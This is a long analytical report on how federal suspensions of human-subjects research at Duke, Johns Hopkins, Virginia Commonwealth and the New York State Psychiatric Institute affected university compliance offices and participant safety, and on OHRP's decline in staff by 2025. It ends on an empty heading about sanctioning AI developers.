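OPRR suspended research at about one in twenty of the institutions it investigated around 1999. At the same rate, five investigations a year would lead to one suspension every four years, compared with about one every three months in OPRR's busiest period. This estimate is rough because an office that opens fewer cases may choose the worst ones, which would raise the rate, but OHRP also said it had been using its evaluations to settle broad policy questions, which seldom call for a suspension.

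Some of the decline came from a rise in the share of allegations that OHRP considered outside its jurisdiction, from 10% in 2006 to 54% in 2015. But even if half of the 456 later allegations were outside its authority, OHRP opened an evaluation for only about one in ten of the rest. It also settled some matters informally. After a complaint that a surgeon was performing experimental operations without a board's approval, for example, OHRP contacted the institution, which made him take more training and withdraw a publication. That may have been enough, but OHRP issued no public finding that other hospitals could learn from.

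A dispute over one trial may also have made the office more cautious. OHRP had found that the consent form in SUPPORT, a study comparing standard treatments at 23 institutions, did not properly inform participants. The director of NIH disagreed in a medical journal, and NIH encouraged OHRP to reverse its decision. OHRP kept the finding but suspended its demand for corrections. The Inspector General's staff thought the public argument might have led OHRP to act less decisively. In a later case, OHRP asked its superiors for permission before requesting documents from NIH. But OHRP told the Inspector General's staff that it had reversed only one finding in 492 evaluations since 2000, so it does not seem to have given up its conclusions under pressure.

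Routine inspections, which need no complaint, could make up for some of this. In GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), OHRP officials said they aimed for three or four a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections of review boards a year between 2010 and 2021. The two agencies oversee about 2,300 boards in the United States, so at that pace they would need about 17 years to inspect each one once. GAO found that neither agency had assessed whether it was inspecting enough boards.

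### An office of about ten people

In 2017 OHRP had 22 staff, according to the Inspector General. Four of them, including a temporary fellow, oversaw compliance at more than 13,000 institutions, a job once done by as many as eight people. OHRP's budget had stayed at about $6.9 million a year since 2000, so inflation had reduced its value.

The office has since shrunk much further. Public Citizen reports that it fell to about ten staff in the spring of 2025, compared with about 40 at full staffing, and that the administration also disbanded the office's outside advisory committee. Puresource News gives the same staff figure and adds that OHRP had gone about a year without heads for its policy, compliance and education divisions. Buchanan, who has left, said the administration had "squashed us like a bug." An HHS spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, said that OHRP "remains fully engaged and capable."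 Julie Kaneshiro took early retirement. She had signed the letters that restricted the institute's assurance, restored it and closed the case.

Molly Klote became OHRP's director at the start of 2025 and lost her job that July. She told Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, that she wanted to deregulate, but she had also persuaded NIH to pay for routine audits of the research it funds at outside institutions. The plan stopped after the NIH official who had agreed to it retired suddenly. Such audits might have found failing institutions before anyone died.

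OHRP's own figures show that it had 17 open cases at the start of fiscal year 2019 and still had ten at the start of fiscal 2025. By the second half of fiscal 2025 it had two. The New York case was one of those closed, and OHRP may have resolved others properly. But over the same period complaints about research on people rose every quarter, from 25 to 40, and they reached 47 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. None of the three cases open in that quarter was a routine evaluation.

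The legal power to stop an institution's research has not changed in 2026. In June, HHS still listed a compliance division within OHRP that investigates breaches and decides what action to take. OHRP may, however, come to oversee less research. In June 2025 it announced that it would remove the box on the assurance form that lets an institution voluntarily apply the federal rules to research without federal support. *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* (Report on Research Compliance, 2026) reported that OHRP had not followed up by January 2026 and linked this to the loss of staff.

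The New York case shows that OHRP was willing to suspend research across a prestigious institute as recently as 2023, and university leaders will remember that for some time. They also have reason to fear other agencies. NIMH found the gap in the institute's report and suspended three of Rutherford's other grants before OHRP arrived, and the FDA has its own inspectors. A university whose research has killed someone, and whose funder is already asking questions, should still take the possibility of a suspension seriously.

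An institution with weak review and no known death now faces little threat of a federal suspension. OHRP is unlikely to visit one uninvited, and it might not have the staff to pursue a second case as large as New York's. Puresource News reported that the institute signed an agreement in December 2024 calling for at least one federal visit within a year, and that the visit had not taken place. The report gets some other dates wrong, but a missed visit would be consistent with the caveat about resources in OHRP's closing letter.

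A small office can still suspend an institution's research by letter, but it needs many more people to judge whether the institution has fixed its problems. The next institution suspended may therefore wait even longer than the New York institute did, or may restart before anyone has checked the fixes.

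## Whether and how suspensions strengthened internal compliance offices

OHRP now has about ten staff, so institutions' own compliance offices do most of the daily work of protecting participants. Their staff prepare studies for the review boards, keep the boards' records, audit researchers and report breaches. A suspension that strengthens such an office can keep benefiting participants long after the regulator has closed the case. An office is stronger, as the term is used here, if it has more review boards, staff and money, answers to a more senior official, can stop a study, and finds investigators more willing to do what it asks. Outsiders could count or observe all of these, but universities have published few of the numbers.

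### Three universities before and after

Duke, Johns Hopkins and Virginia Commonwealth all enlarged their review systems after their suspensions.

| | Duke's medical center | Hopkins' medical school and Bayview | Virginia Commonwealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards before | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Boards after | 5 (by October 2003) | 5 (by August 2002) | 3 (by December 2000) |
| Studies per board, roughly | 2,200, then 440 | 800, then 480 | 1,500, then 370 |
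| Staff | Not given | More, number not given | More, number not given |
| Yearly budget | $200,000, then over $1.5 million | Not given | Not given |
| Senior official in charge | Not given | New vice dean for clinical investigation | Not given |

The figures for studies per board are rough. Those for Duke and Hopkins are based on the assumption that the number of studies stayed the same, and an outside board handled many of the re-reviews at Virginia Commonwealth. But the drop is so large at all three institutions that better data would probably still show one.

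Ross McKinney, the vice dean for research at Duke's medical school, gave the Duke Chronicle the budget figures in October 2003. If Duke was still reviewing about 2,200 protocols a year, its spending rose from about $90 to nearly $700 per protocol. Sarah Babb's *Regulating Human Research* (2020), a sociologist's history of review boards, cites a 2007 survey in which the median academic medical center spent $781,224 a year on its boards. Duke was spending about twice that in 2003. The real increase may have been smaller, because Duke's grants office ran the board before the suspension and may have paid some of the costs from its own budget.

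Hopkins does not seem to have published staff counts or budgets for its compliance office from before or after its suspension. The best account comes from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2002), which sent three staff back to Baltimore in June 2002 to meet the medical school's leaders, the review board chairs and more than 25 board members. They found that Hopkins had hired more staff, including a regulatory affairs group and a group to support the boards' computer systems. On August 23, 2002, OHRP lifted the restriction that had followed the three-day suspension, 13 months after imposing it.

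According to VCU News, OHRP credited Virginia Commonwealth with expanding the professional and administrative staff who support its boards, again without giving a number. OHRP called the systems at both universities "markedly enhanced" and their education programs "multifaceted." The matching words suggest that officials used a template, so the praise is weaker evidence than the number of boards.

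Federal rules already allowed review boards to stop a study by suspending their approval. The federal suspensions did not add to that legal power, but they may have changed how readily boards used it. None of the three universities seems to have reported how many studies its boards halted before and after, which would be the most direct measure of an office's authority.

New boards also take time to become effective. When Hopkins' boards re-reviewed studies in the summer of 2001, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) found that the chairs of the medical school's boards dominated many discussions and discouraged members from raising important issues. One board approved a brain-imaging study of cocaine craving that paid drug users $600 to $700 for two to four days, with little discussion of whether the payment might pressure them into joining. By June 2002, about a year after the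 suspension, OHRP thought the members understood the ethics and the rules better.

### Orders to add staff, and fear of another stop

A regulator's letter can get a compliance office the staff it has lacked. Federal rules in 2001 required institutions to give their review boards enough staff to review studies and keep records. The Office for Human Research Protections cited this rule when it told Hopkins that its medical school needed more professional and clerical staff. Any administrator who had been asking for another assistant could then show the dean a federal finding, and the university needed a plan addressing that finding to get its assurance back.

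In April 2000 the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that OPRR's enforcement had led to more support for review boards at a number of the institutions it had faulted, and "quite likely" at others that knew of the enforcement. But the Inspector General complained that nobody had developed indicators of adequate resources. OPRR could tell a university that it needed more staff but had no standard for how many, so the university largely decided the number itself.

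A letter was sometimes enough to get an institution to strengthen its oversight, though at Duke letters alone were not. Hopkins set up its medical school's second review board after OHRP wrote to it in October 2000, nine months before the suspension.

Orders explain only part of the growth, because both universities went beyond them. OPRR had asked Duke for a second board, and by 2003 Duke's medical center had five. Hopkins had promised four boards under its assurance and had five a year later. McKinney attributed Duke's new boards and larger budget to the stoppage, and conceded, "We weren't giving adequate attention to any one study." Some leaders may therefore have expanded oversight because they saw the problem clearly for the first time, and others because they feared a second stoppage.

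Duke's budget rose by about $1.3 million a year, far more than the risk of losing research money in another four-day suspension could justify. Its leaders must have feared something worse, or have wanted the extra boards for other reasons, such as faster reviews. In *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of Babb's book published by the American Association of University Professors, the historian Zachary Schrag concludes from Babb's interviews that research institutions prefer a high but predictable expense to an unpredictable federal penalty. On that view, Duke was buying insurance and accepted that it would cost more than the average loss.

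Babb adds that vague rules made the fear worse, because federal officials punished institutions for violations without fully defining what compliance required. Universities responded by reading the rules as strictly as possible, which she calls "hypercompliance," and by hiring skilled staff to interpret them. An office that grows for this reason can become stronger without helping anyone. For example, universities began to apply the rules to unfunded social research and to exempt projects, although the rules had not changed.

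Hopkins may be an example of a suspension leading to stricter review beyond the suspended institutions. OHRP did not suspend research at Homewood, the university's arts and sciences campus. But *Undergrad research approval difficult after subject death* (Youdin, 2004) found that psychology students there had to fill in new online forms with a yes-or-no answer for each possible risk, and had to recruit with flyers instead of approaching fellow students directly. Howard Egeth, a former chair of the Homewood board, said that the procedure was stricter but the rules were basically the same. The new forms usefully made students think about dangers that the old forms had not drawn attention to. But a typical student project was a survey about friendships and freshman housing, and approvals took so long that the department was considering dropping the experiments from its required course.

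### Authority over reluctant investigators

Suspensions plausibly strengthen compliance officers in disputes with senior researchers, although none of the published accounts of these suspensions records an officer winning such a dispute. An officer who wants a prominent surgeon to rewrite a consent form often ranks below the surgeon and brings in no grants. After a suspension, the officer can argue that one researcher's carelessness could close every other researcher's laboratory. That risk also gives department heads who would once have backed the surgeon a reason to back the officer.

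The closest example comes from Duke in 2003, when administrators wanted the campus review board, which handled social and behavioral research, to work more closely with the medical center's boards. The four-day suspension in 1999 had not affected the campus board because that board was separate. Linda George, who chaired it, told the Duke Chronicle that many people asked, "What if it happens to the Medical Center again?" Staff were still citing the suspension four years later, but to protect the campus board's independence, not to make an investigator change a study.

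The New York Psychiatric Institute's written agreement with OHRP allows concerns from outside monitors to halt enrollment in a study, without the monitors having to persuade anyone that OHRP might intervene again.

The threat of another suspension can also fail while research is still stopped, when it should be most persuasive, as it did during the hasty re-reviews at Hopkins. Everyone has a reason to hurry then, so the threat may strengthen the compliance staff's position only after work resumes.

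No one knows whether investigators became more willing to comply. Before the suspension at Hopkins, OHRP had found that investigators there respected the review process, so there may have been little resistance. Ariane Lewis, an experienced student researcher at Hopkins, told Youdin that the main difference was more paperwork. She suggested that the class still go through the steps of designing an experiment but make up the data, so that nobody would have to wait for approval.

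Greg Koski, OHRP's director, seems to have worried about grudging obedience too. According to Bor, he asked Hopkins' department chairmen in November 2001 for "a culture of conscience rather than a culture of compliance." An investigator who follows the rules only to keep the office out of trouble will probably ignore them where the office can't check.

### A new profession and its accreditors

Babb writes that until the late 1990s, an unpaid professor typically ran a university's review board with the help of one clerical assistant. By 2007, more than half of the offices in a national survey had at least three full-time staff, and some had nine or more. A growing share of these employees held advanced degrees. They began making decisions that professors had once made, such as whether a project was exempt from review, and telling researchers what to change in a proposal before the board saw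 it. The more experienced ones joined the boards and could vote on the riskiest studies.

Babb argues that paid staff were better suited to what inspectors looked for. OPRR and OHRP mainly checked whether a board had followed the required procedure every time and could prove it. Staff who spend all day keeping such records become better at it than professors who have laboratories to run. Staff can also handle routine studies faster, which matters to a university that wants its trials to start.

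The new staff's work soon became a career. The nonprofit Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R) trains administrators and, AAUP notes, credentials them as Certified IRB Professionals. At Hopkins, OHRP's 2001 correspondence listed the person who ran the medical school's review office as an administrator. Today an associate dean, Megan Singleton, directs the program. She is a lawyer with a bioethics degree and the IRB certification, and she sits on PRIM&R's board, according to WCG's *Megan Kasimatis Singleton*.

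In 2001 the field also gained an accrediting body, the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP). An accreditor can spread changes to universities that no regulator has punished. Relias Media's *IRBs combine to better use resources, expertise* reports that Washington University merged its two review boards after officials considered AAHRPP's recommendations. The merger gave the main campus access to the medical school board's much larger staff. Duke expected an accreditation visit in spring 2004, and Hopkins told NIH in a grant application that it intended to apply for accreditation.

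The suspensions helped bring about accreditation, but they were not the only cause. In January 2000, eight months after Duke's suspension, its chancellor for health affairs, Ralph Snyderman, and its medical dean, Edward Holmes, called in *Science* for institutions to be accredited and for board members and investigators to be certified. Duke Health's *Federal Oversight of Clinical Trials Needs to be Simplified to Increase Effectiveness* summarizes their article. The Department of Veterans Affairs, whose West Los Angeles hospital had lost its assurance in 1999, had accreditation standards by August 2001, Applied Clinical Trials reported. But the Inspector General had already called for outside evaluations of review boards in 1998, and PRIM&R was developing standards by early 2000.

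Compliance careers and accreditation can outlast the fear of suspension that encouraged them. OHRP has shrunk, but Johns Hopkins Medicine still places its program under a vice dean for clinical investigation, a post it created after the suspension. The office also bills many commercially funded studies for review, so its funding does not depend entirely on a dean who remembers the 2001 suspension. An accredited university would have to explain to its accreditor why it was cutting the office, even if no federal inspector asked.

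Some universities spend compliance money on for-profit boards that review studies for them, which does not build up the internal office. Babb reports that in 2018 the largest of these boards charged $1,864 per study and another $1,076 for each principal investigator, with further fees for yearly reviews and changes. A university that sends its riskiest trials to such a board may get competent review, but its own staff lose practice in judging those trials.

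### Other reasons the offices grew

The amount of research was increasing anyway. Snyderman and Holmes wrote that Duke reviewed 400 protocols in 1974 and about 2,200 a year by 2000. Multicenter trials, which run at many hospitals, added to the boards' workload. *Preparation and patience is new job mantra* cites University of Colorado researchers who argued that local boards were never designed to oversee so many of these trials.

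Research growth can enlarge a review office without any suspension. Emory raised its office's budget by 80% and doubled its number of protocol analysts to keep pace with a decade of growth in sponsored research (Korschun 2006, *Enhancements to IRB follows decade of growth*). The University of Pittsburgh, which is not on the lists of suspended institutions, planned to go from four boards to six in 2002. The review staff at the University of Texas in Houston also expanded rapidly, according to *IRBs support IOM recommendations*.

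These examples suggest that Duke and Hopkins would eventually have expanded too, but growth doesn't explain the timing well. Duke's workload rose more than fivefold in 25 years, yet it still had one board in 1998. It added four more in the four years after the suspension. Each of the five would have had about 440 protocols, close to the load of Duke's single board in 1974. The suspension seems to have forced Duke to catch up with decades of growth. Duke's five boards in 2003 were also in line with Emory's four and Pittsburgh's planned six, so a suspension may mostly bring a lagging institution up to the level of its peers.

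The HHS Inspector General's June 1998 report, *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform*, warned that boards had too much work and too few resources, but said it did not claim "widespread abuses" of participants. On its own, the report seems to have achieved little. Two years later, the same office found that the government had acted on few of the report's recommendations, apart from enforcement, and Duke had not added a board in the 11 months between the report and Duke's suspension. But the Inspector General also described OPRR's tougher enforcement as a response to the report. If so, the report partly caused the suspensions, and the two are not competing explanations.

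Federal training requirements explain some of the new education programs. In April 2000 no general federal rule required training for investigators or board members, but by October 2001 HHS required it for investigators applying for NIH grants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Hopkins would therefore have had to train many of its researchers even without the suspension. But Duke promised an education program in June 1999, before this requirement existed, and a training requirement would not lead a university to create more boards.

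The government also helped pay for better systems. NIH gave Duke $250,000 in 2002 for an electronic review system and training, and gave Hopkins the same amount in 2003 for similar work. These sums were small compared with Duke's yearly budget, but federal grants, as well as the suspension, contributed to Hopkins' new computer systems.

Lawsuits are a weaker explanation for the country as a whole. The law behind the review boards gives participants no right to sue when it is breached, and Babb reports that lawsuits involving the boards are rare. Hopkins is an exception. It reached a confidential settlement with Ellen Roche's father, and in August 2001, a month after the suspension, Maryland's highest court harshly criticized a lead-paint study that a Hopkins board had approved. The court compared it to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated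 for decades. That ruling might have led Hopkins to hire more compliance staff even without the suspension.

Bad publicity is the hardest influence to separate from the suspensions, because newspapers covered them heavily. Lewis, the Hopkins student, described Roche's death as a "publicity nightmare," and review administrators told Babb that they felt a duty to keep their institutions out of negative headlines. At Duke and Virginia Commonwealth there was no death to report, so most of the bad press came from the suspension itself and was part of the sanction's effect. At Hopkins, reporters were writing about Roche before OHRP acted.

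Universities also criticized themselves. In June 2000 a task force of the AAU (2000), an association of research universities, conceded that researchers and administrative staff had not always had the training they needed and that campuses had not monitored their own systems enough. Leaders who agreed had a reason to improve their offices even without the threat of suspension. But the task force was writing after two years of suspensions, when these problems would have been hard to deny.

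### Evidence that could separate the causes

The best evidence now available on whether the suspensions caused the expansion is its timing. Each university expanded after its own suspension. Growth in research, the 1998 report and the general press coverage affected all three at about the same time, so if they had caused the expansion, the new boards should have appeared at about the same time too. Duke promised its second board within three weeks of its suspension on May 10, 1999. Virginia Commonwealth had gone from one board to three by December 2000, 11 months after it lost its assurance. Hopkins had heard the same national warnings, but it added only one board before its suspension in July 2001, after a letter from OHRP, and two more in the 13 months after the suspension.

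This is fairly good evidence that the suspensions caused at least the first new boards, but three universities are a small sample, and they are the ones whose reforms left a public record. The Alabama campus on Black's list of suspended institutions, for example, seems to have left no comparable account of its review office.

Testing whether suspensions strengthened compliance offices would require yearly figures for review boards, full-time staff, budgets and active studies at every institution with a multiple project assurance, from about 1995 to 2005. Researchers could match each suspended university with others of similar size and research growth. If the suspended universities added staff faster after their suspensions than the matched ones did over the same years, research growth and national policy could not explain the difference. Counts of the studies each board halted or changed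 would show whether the new staff used their authority.

The most useful comparison would be between the suspended institutions and those that OPRR investigated around 1999 but did not suspend. Many of the latter presumably received critical letters and had to make corrections, so the comparison would show what effect a suspension had beyond that of a letter. It would still favor the suspensions somewhat, because OPRR probably suspended research at the institutions with the weakest offices, which had the most room to improve. Duke partly avoids this problem because its actions before and after the suspension can be compared, and it committed to a June date for its second board only afterward.

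Effects on universities that were not suspended are harder to isolate, because all of them could have learned of Duke's suspension. Babb found that review offices grew rapidly at universities and medical centers with large amounts of federally funded biomedical research, but only modestly at liberal arts colleges, which had little federal money to lose. Fear of suspension would produce this pattern, but the institutions with the most to lose also had the fastest-growing workloads. A better comparison would take hospitals with similar growth in trials, some funded mainly by federal grants and others by drug companies. Losing an assurance would have stopped most research at the federally funded hospitals and much less at the others. If the federally funded hospitals hired compliance staff sooner, after allowing for differences in the kinds of trials they ran, fear of suspension would be a more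 likely explanation than workload.

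## Whether stronger compliance offices made participants safer

More review boards and a bigger compliance budget make a university's studies safer only if its researchers follow the rules more closely and those rules prevent injuries. Duke, Johns Hopkins and Virginia Commonwealth clearly enlarged their offices after their suspensions, and there are some signs that institutions followed the rules better. Nobody has shown that research then injured or killed fewer people.

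The New York State Psychiatric Institute had a new compliance office but still found researchers breaking the rules on enrollment. Researchers who follow the rules can also harm participants if the review board has approved a dangerous protocol. Ellen Roche died at Johns Hopkins after inhaling hexamethonium, as the approved protocol called for.

### When the stricter period began

Comparing safety before and after the crackdown requires a date for the crackdown. Regulators had stopped research at several institutions before Roche died at Johns Hopkins. Scott Alexander mistakenly blamed the crackdown on her death in his review of Simon Whitney's *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023), an attack on the way review boards work. *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, an online post correcting him, quotes a count of eight such stoppages by 2000, one more than the Inspector General's. Its writer drafted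 it with an AI model and checked the links by hand. Official documents confirm its main dates.

Official accounts also differ about what prompted the crackdown. The health secretary's outside committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), attributes it to hearings that Congressman Christopher Shays chaired in 1997. The HHS Office of Inspector General thought OPRR was responding to a report the Inspector General's office had issued in June 1998. The hearings may have put pressure on OPRR, but it stepped up its site visits only after June 1998, and the first suspension of the series, at Rush, came that fall.

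Most of the suspensions came before Roche's death, so anyone who uses her death as the dividing date for a before-and-after comparison will misjudge their effect. The right dividing date is when enforcement became stricter, which was before both Jesse Gelsinger and Roche died, so neither death can explain the change. Their deaths also don't prove that stricter enforcement failed, because regulators had not yet suspended research at Pennsylvania or Hopkins.

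### Whether institutions followed the rules better

The best numbers come from OHRP staff, who reviewed the office's determination letters twice. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* covers the five years from August 2002 and updates an earlier review, whose coverage began in October 1998. The figures in the last two rows of the table were calculated by division.

| | October 1998 to June 2002 | August 2002 to August 2007 |
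|---|---|---|
| Letters | 269 | 235 |
| Institutions | 155 | 146 |
| Faults cited | 1,120 | 762 |
| Faults per letter | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Letters per month | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Faults per letter fell by more than a fifth, which may mean that boards improved. But the fall may also reflect which institutions OHRP chose to investigate and how closely it looked, and it was sending fewer letters. The earlier review starts at about the time of the first suspensions, so there is no figure for the years before them.

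Later counts are even harder to interpret. According to the trade newsletter Report on Research Compliance (RRC), OHRP opened a record low of six cases in 2009. But Borror and colleagues, in *Incident Reports and Corrective Actions Received by OHRP*, reviewed 6,511 reports that institutions had sent the office between 2008 and 2014, and found more in 2009 than in any other year. A change in the office probably explains the low number of cases, which some observers linked to the arrival of a new director, Jerry Menikoff, in late 2008.

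The incident reports do describe real breaches. Relias Media's *'Serious Noncompliance' the Leading Incident Reported to OHRP* gives 2,943 instances of serious noncompliance and 583 of continuing noncompliance. A common type was changing a study without board approval. These changes included giving a treatment differently from the approved plan, which can injure participants, and paying participants more than the protocol allowed, which usually doesn't injure anyone. A better compliance office will find and report more breaches of both kinds, so a rising total can mean that oversight has improved.

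### The critics' case

Norman Fost and Robert Levine, two physicians with long experience running review boards, argued in 2007 that fear of a shutdown had led boards to focus more on documentation. In their view, the suspensions had changed conduct for the worse.

Burris and Welsh read OHRP's enforcement letters the same year and concluded that the office concerned itself mostly with procedure and paperwork. OHRP's own count gives them some support. According to *Common compliance problems* (2004), 1,014 of the 1,120 faults in the first set of letters, about nine in ten, concerned the review boards. An administrator who read the letters would have concluded that the government mostly punished the conduct of committees. Even SACHRP, which wants more inspections, concedes that inspectors tend to emphasize what they can easily measure, such as whether enough members attended.

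Ralph Snyderman and Edward Holmes, the leaders of Duke's medical center, had made a more practical complaint in *Science* in January 2000. As Duke Health summarizes it, they objected to the rule that made boards read every federal grant application in full, including the budget, before the funding decision. Fewer than a third of applications won funding, so about two-thirds of this work served no purpose. The work of several regulators also overlapped. If the FDA audited an institution over a problem, OPRR would hear of it and audit the institution too, and the reverse could happen. Snyderman and Holmes wanted one agency, one set of rules, and a way for institutions to get their procedures approved in advance.

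They had an obvious interest, since OPRR had suspended Duke eight months earlier, partly over grant applications. But their arithmetic is sound, and their plan still had boards screen proposals first, then fully review those likely to be funded. That would have kept the safeguard that mattered in New York, where the funded application described a medication withdrawal that the board had never approved.

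Fear can also keep researchers away from the board. *Regulating Creativity* (Bledsoe et al., 2007) describes researchers who worry that a mistake could cost their university all its federal funding, and who respond with "resentful compliance" or "fearful avoidance." Avoidance is more dangerous because the board then has no chance to notice risks that the investigator missed. Bledsoe and her colleagues acknowledge that board members do notice such risks, though they found no credible assessment of whether review protects people.

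Whitney's main concern is the patients outside the study, who wait longer for a treatment while boards deliberate and may die waiting. The usual example is Peter Pronovost's program to prevent infections in intensive care. *Subject to Review*, a critical commentary, cites an estimate that the program saved 1,500 lives in 18 months in Michigan. OHRP then ruled that it was research on people and stopped it. A program of that size saves about 83 people a month, so if the halt delayed its spread to other hospitals by even one month, far more people could have died than the two whose deaths brought OHRP to Hopkins and New York.

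This is the strongest argument against strict oversight, because it includes the deaths that oversight may cause as well as those it may prevent. It is less clear how far the argument applies to suspensions, since OHRP did not withdraw anyone's assurance over the Michigan program. OHRP decided that the rules applied to an effort to improve ordinary care, which is a reason to narrow the definition of research. The figure of 83 a month is also right only if other hospitals would have adopted the program promptly and done as well with it.

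Most experimental treatments are also unlike Pronovost's program. Many turn out to be useless and some do harm, and delaying those either makes no difference to patients or protects them. A fair estimate of the effect of delay would average over everything that review held up, including the failures, and would separate halts of a few days from those that lasted most of a year. Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made a similar case against the boards in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). Annas, in *Research Censorship on Campus*, found it "simultaneously over-the-top and compelling," which also seems an accurate description of the argument from delay.

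### The reply

Defenders of enforcement answer that regulators mostly punished failures of review. The boards at Hopkins had not discussed most of the protocols they approved, and the Inspector General considered the deficiencies OPRR cited in its letters substantive. RRC also reports that almost two-thirds of the 762 faults OHRP cited between 2002 and 2007 concerned the conditions a study must meet for approval, such as minimizing risks.

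That seems to contradict Burris and Welsh, but much of the disagreement is about how to classify a fault. Suppose OHRP finds that a board approved a drug trial without enough information to judge its risks. A critic can call this a paperwork fault, because a document was missing, while a defender can call it a failure to protect people, because judging the risks is the board's job. To settle this, someone would have to check whether the missing document would have changed the decision in each study, which recounting the letters would not show.

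Others think enforcement has been too weak. Carome (2017), who wrote OPRR's letters to Duke in 1998 and 1999, protested the decline of enforcement in *Outrage of the Month*, published in Public Citizen's newsletter. When Senator Chuck Grassley asked HHS about a trial that had tested an experimental vaccine on people without the protections the law requires, Public Citizen wrote to him that OHRP's enforcement had become "moribund." In its summary, *Letter Calling on Senator Chuck Grassley to Examine OHRP’s Failure*, the group added that when the office passes over allegations, it signals to researchers that it will probably not investigate even serious ones. This is the sentinel effect in reverse, and it is plausible for the same reasons, but Public Citizen had no more data on injuries than the critics did.

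Adil Shamoo and Jesse Gelsinger's father, Paul, wrote in *Eight Years after Jesse’s Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer* that participants were no safer than when Jesse died. They blamed this mainly on a lack of federal oversight, and said the rules cover only research with federal money or on products under FDA review. If they are right, a stronger compliance office does little for people in studies the rules don't cover.

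The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The introduction to the Hastings Center's essay collection *Reassessing Human Subjects Protections* suggests that protections may be "too stringent in some places, too weak in others." A review board can spend too long on a harmless survey and then rush through a drug trial. More staff would help if they took over the surveys so that the board had more time for the trial, but they would make things worse if they gave the board more paperwork.

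In 2009 GAO reported on a small, direct test of review boards' judgment. Its investigators had contacted three independent boards, companies that review studies for a fee, about a protocol for a medical device that did not exist, and one board approved it. OHRP had also registered a review board that GAO made up, and HHS replied that registration was never meant as a check on competence. Three boards are too few to generalize from, and none belonged to a university. But the test came a decade after the crackdown began, and the board that approved the device stayed in business until GAO exposed it.

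### Why counting deaths cannot settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the number of people killed or injured by research each year, before and after the suspensions, but the United States has no central registry of research participants or injuries, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2019). Federal advisers also lacked such data twenty years earlier. Alta Charo, a lawyer on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, said in Washington Monthly's *Guinea Pigs* (1999) that "we don't have any idea whether the problem is big or small."

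Some deaths would be hard to classify even with a registry. Relias Media describes Tyler Shelton, a three-year-old in a study of a childhood kidney cancer. The researchers placed him in the group for stage I tumors when he belonged in stage II, and he died when the cancer spread. OHRP concluded that his therapy "may have contributed" to his death. He might have died even with the right treatment, but the people keeping a registry of research deaths would still have to decide whether to include him.

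Preventable deaths are also too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose that badly reviewed research kills one participant in 100,000 each year and that a stronger compliance office halves that rate. An institution with 15,000 participants at any time, about as many as Hopkins had in 2001, would then expect one such death about every 7 years before the change and about every 13 years after it.

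| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable deaths expected in ten years at one institution | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Chance of no such death there in ten years | 22% | 47% |
| Preventable deaths expected in ten years at seven such institutions | 10.5 | 5.25 |

Even if the risk had halved at the single institution, there is about a 45% chance that the ten years after the reform would bring at least as many deaths as the ten years before. Pooling seven institutions reduces that chance to about 11%, but the comparison would span twenty years, in which treatments and patients would also have changed. To have an 80% chance of a statistically clear result, the seven institutions would need about 43 years of records on each side of the reform. Over a period that long, nobody could separate the effect of the compliance office from that of medical progress.

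Neither a decade without a death at a suspended university nor a later death there shows whether the suspension worked.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, but the compliance office affects how many of them are reported. Suppose that 30 participants a year suffer serious injuries at a university whose weak office learns of a third of them and so records ten. If a stronger office halved the injuries to 15 and learned of 80% of them, it would record 12. Recorded injuries would rise by a fifth even though actual injuries had fallen by half.

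While revising the Common Rule, federal officials considered making investigators report adverse events to one national database, which OHRP thought might allow comparisons between boards. An adverse event is any medical problem that occurs during a study, whether or not the study caused it. According to GAO, the officials left the database out of the final rule after many commenters doubted that such a count would be valid. The doubts were reasonable, because a cancer hospital would report more events than a sleep laboratory however good its board was. But a database that recorded the type of study and the patients' condition could have accounted for some of that difference.

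### What officials measure instead

In January 2023 GAO reported that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well review boards protect participants, although official bodies had been recommending since 1998 that they find a way to do so. GAO gave several reasons. It found that no validated measure existed, drawing on four reviews of the published research, including Abbott and Grady's systematic review of studies of IRBs (2011). A board's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the sponsor, the investigator and the research staff, and little money was available to study the question.

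OHRP has not inspected more than 1% of the boards it oversees in any year since 2010. Its officials told GAO that recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO pointed out that it was unclear whether this was because there were few problems or because OHRP had inspected too few boards to find them.

HHS accepted GAO's recommendation to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, and OHRP put the question to SACHRP. The committee suggested defining an effective board as one whose well-trained, well-supported members deliberate carefully and promote the protection of participants without burdening researchers needlessly. Most of this definition describes how a board works, and none of it requires counting what happens to participants. For the short term, the committee recommended more of what already existed, such as inspections, accreditation and training, but admitted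 that these are proxies. It called training a surrogate endpoint, a term from drug trials for a result that researchers measure because they cannot easily measure the one they care about. Training does not guarantee careful review, since a fully trained board can still be too busy to read a protocol properly.

OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting in October 2024, where experts discussed four ways of measuring effectiveness. HHS adopted none of them. GAO still marked its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked the agencies only to bring people together to discuss the options. By December 2025 OHRP was working on a dashboard that would combine complaints and incident reports with data on NIH funding, to help it choose which institutions to inspect. HHS said staff cuts would slow the work. The dashboard might direct inspectors to the right places, but it could not show whether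 participants had become safer, because it relies on what people choose to report.

In January 2026, Report on Research Compliance described the first project of the committee that replaced SACHRP, which concerns simpler review of studies that no longer have to follow the federal rules. One speaker called burnout "a real concern in our profession" and presented the simpler procedures as a way to save time. If boards spend the time saved on riskier studies, the project could do more for participants than another round of training, but nobody has announced a plan to check.

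Auditors could better judge whether stronger compliance offices made participants safer by counting common errors that endanger people, such as enrolling participants who do not qualify. If the share of ineligible participants fell from 20% to 10% after a university strengthened its office, an auditor who read about 200 files from before the change and 200 from after it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The New York institute's monitors already check for such errors, so it could publish an error rate without collecting new data.

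## What an equivalent sanction on an AI developer would need

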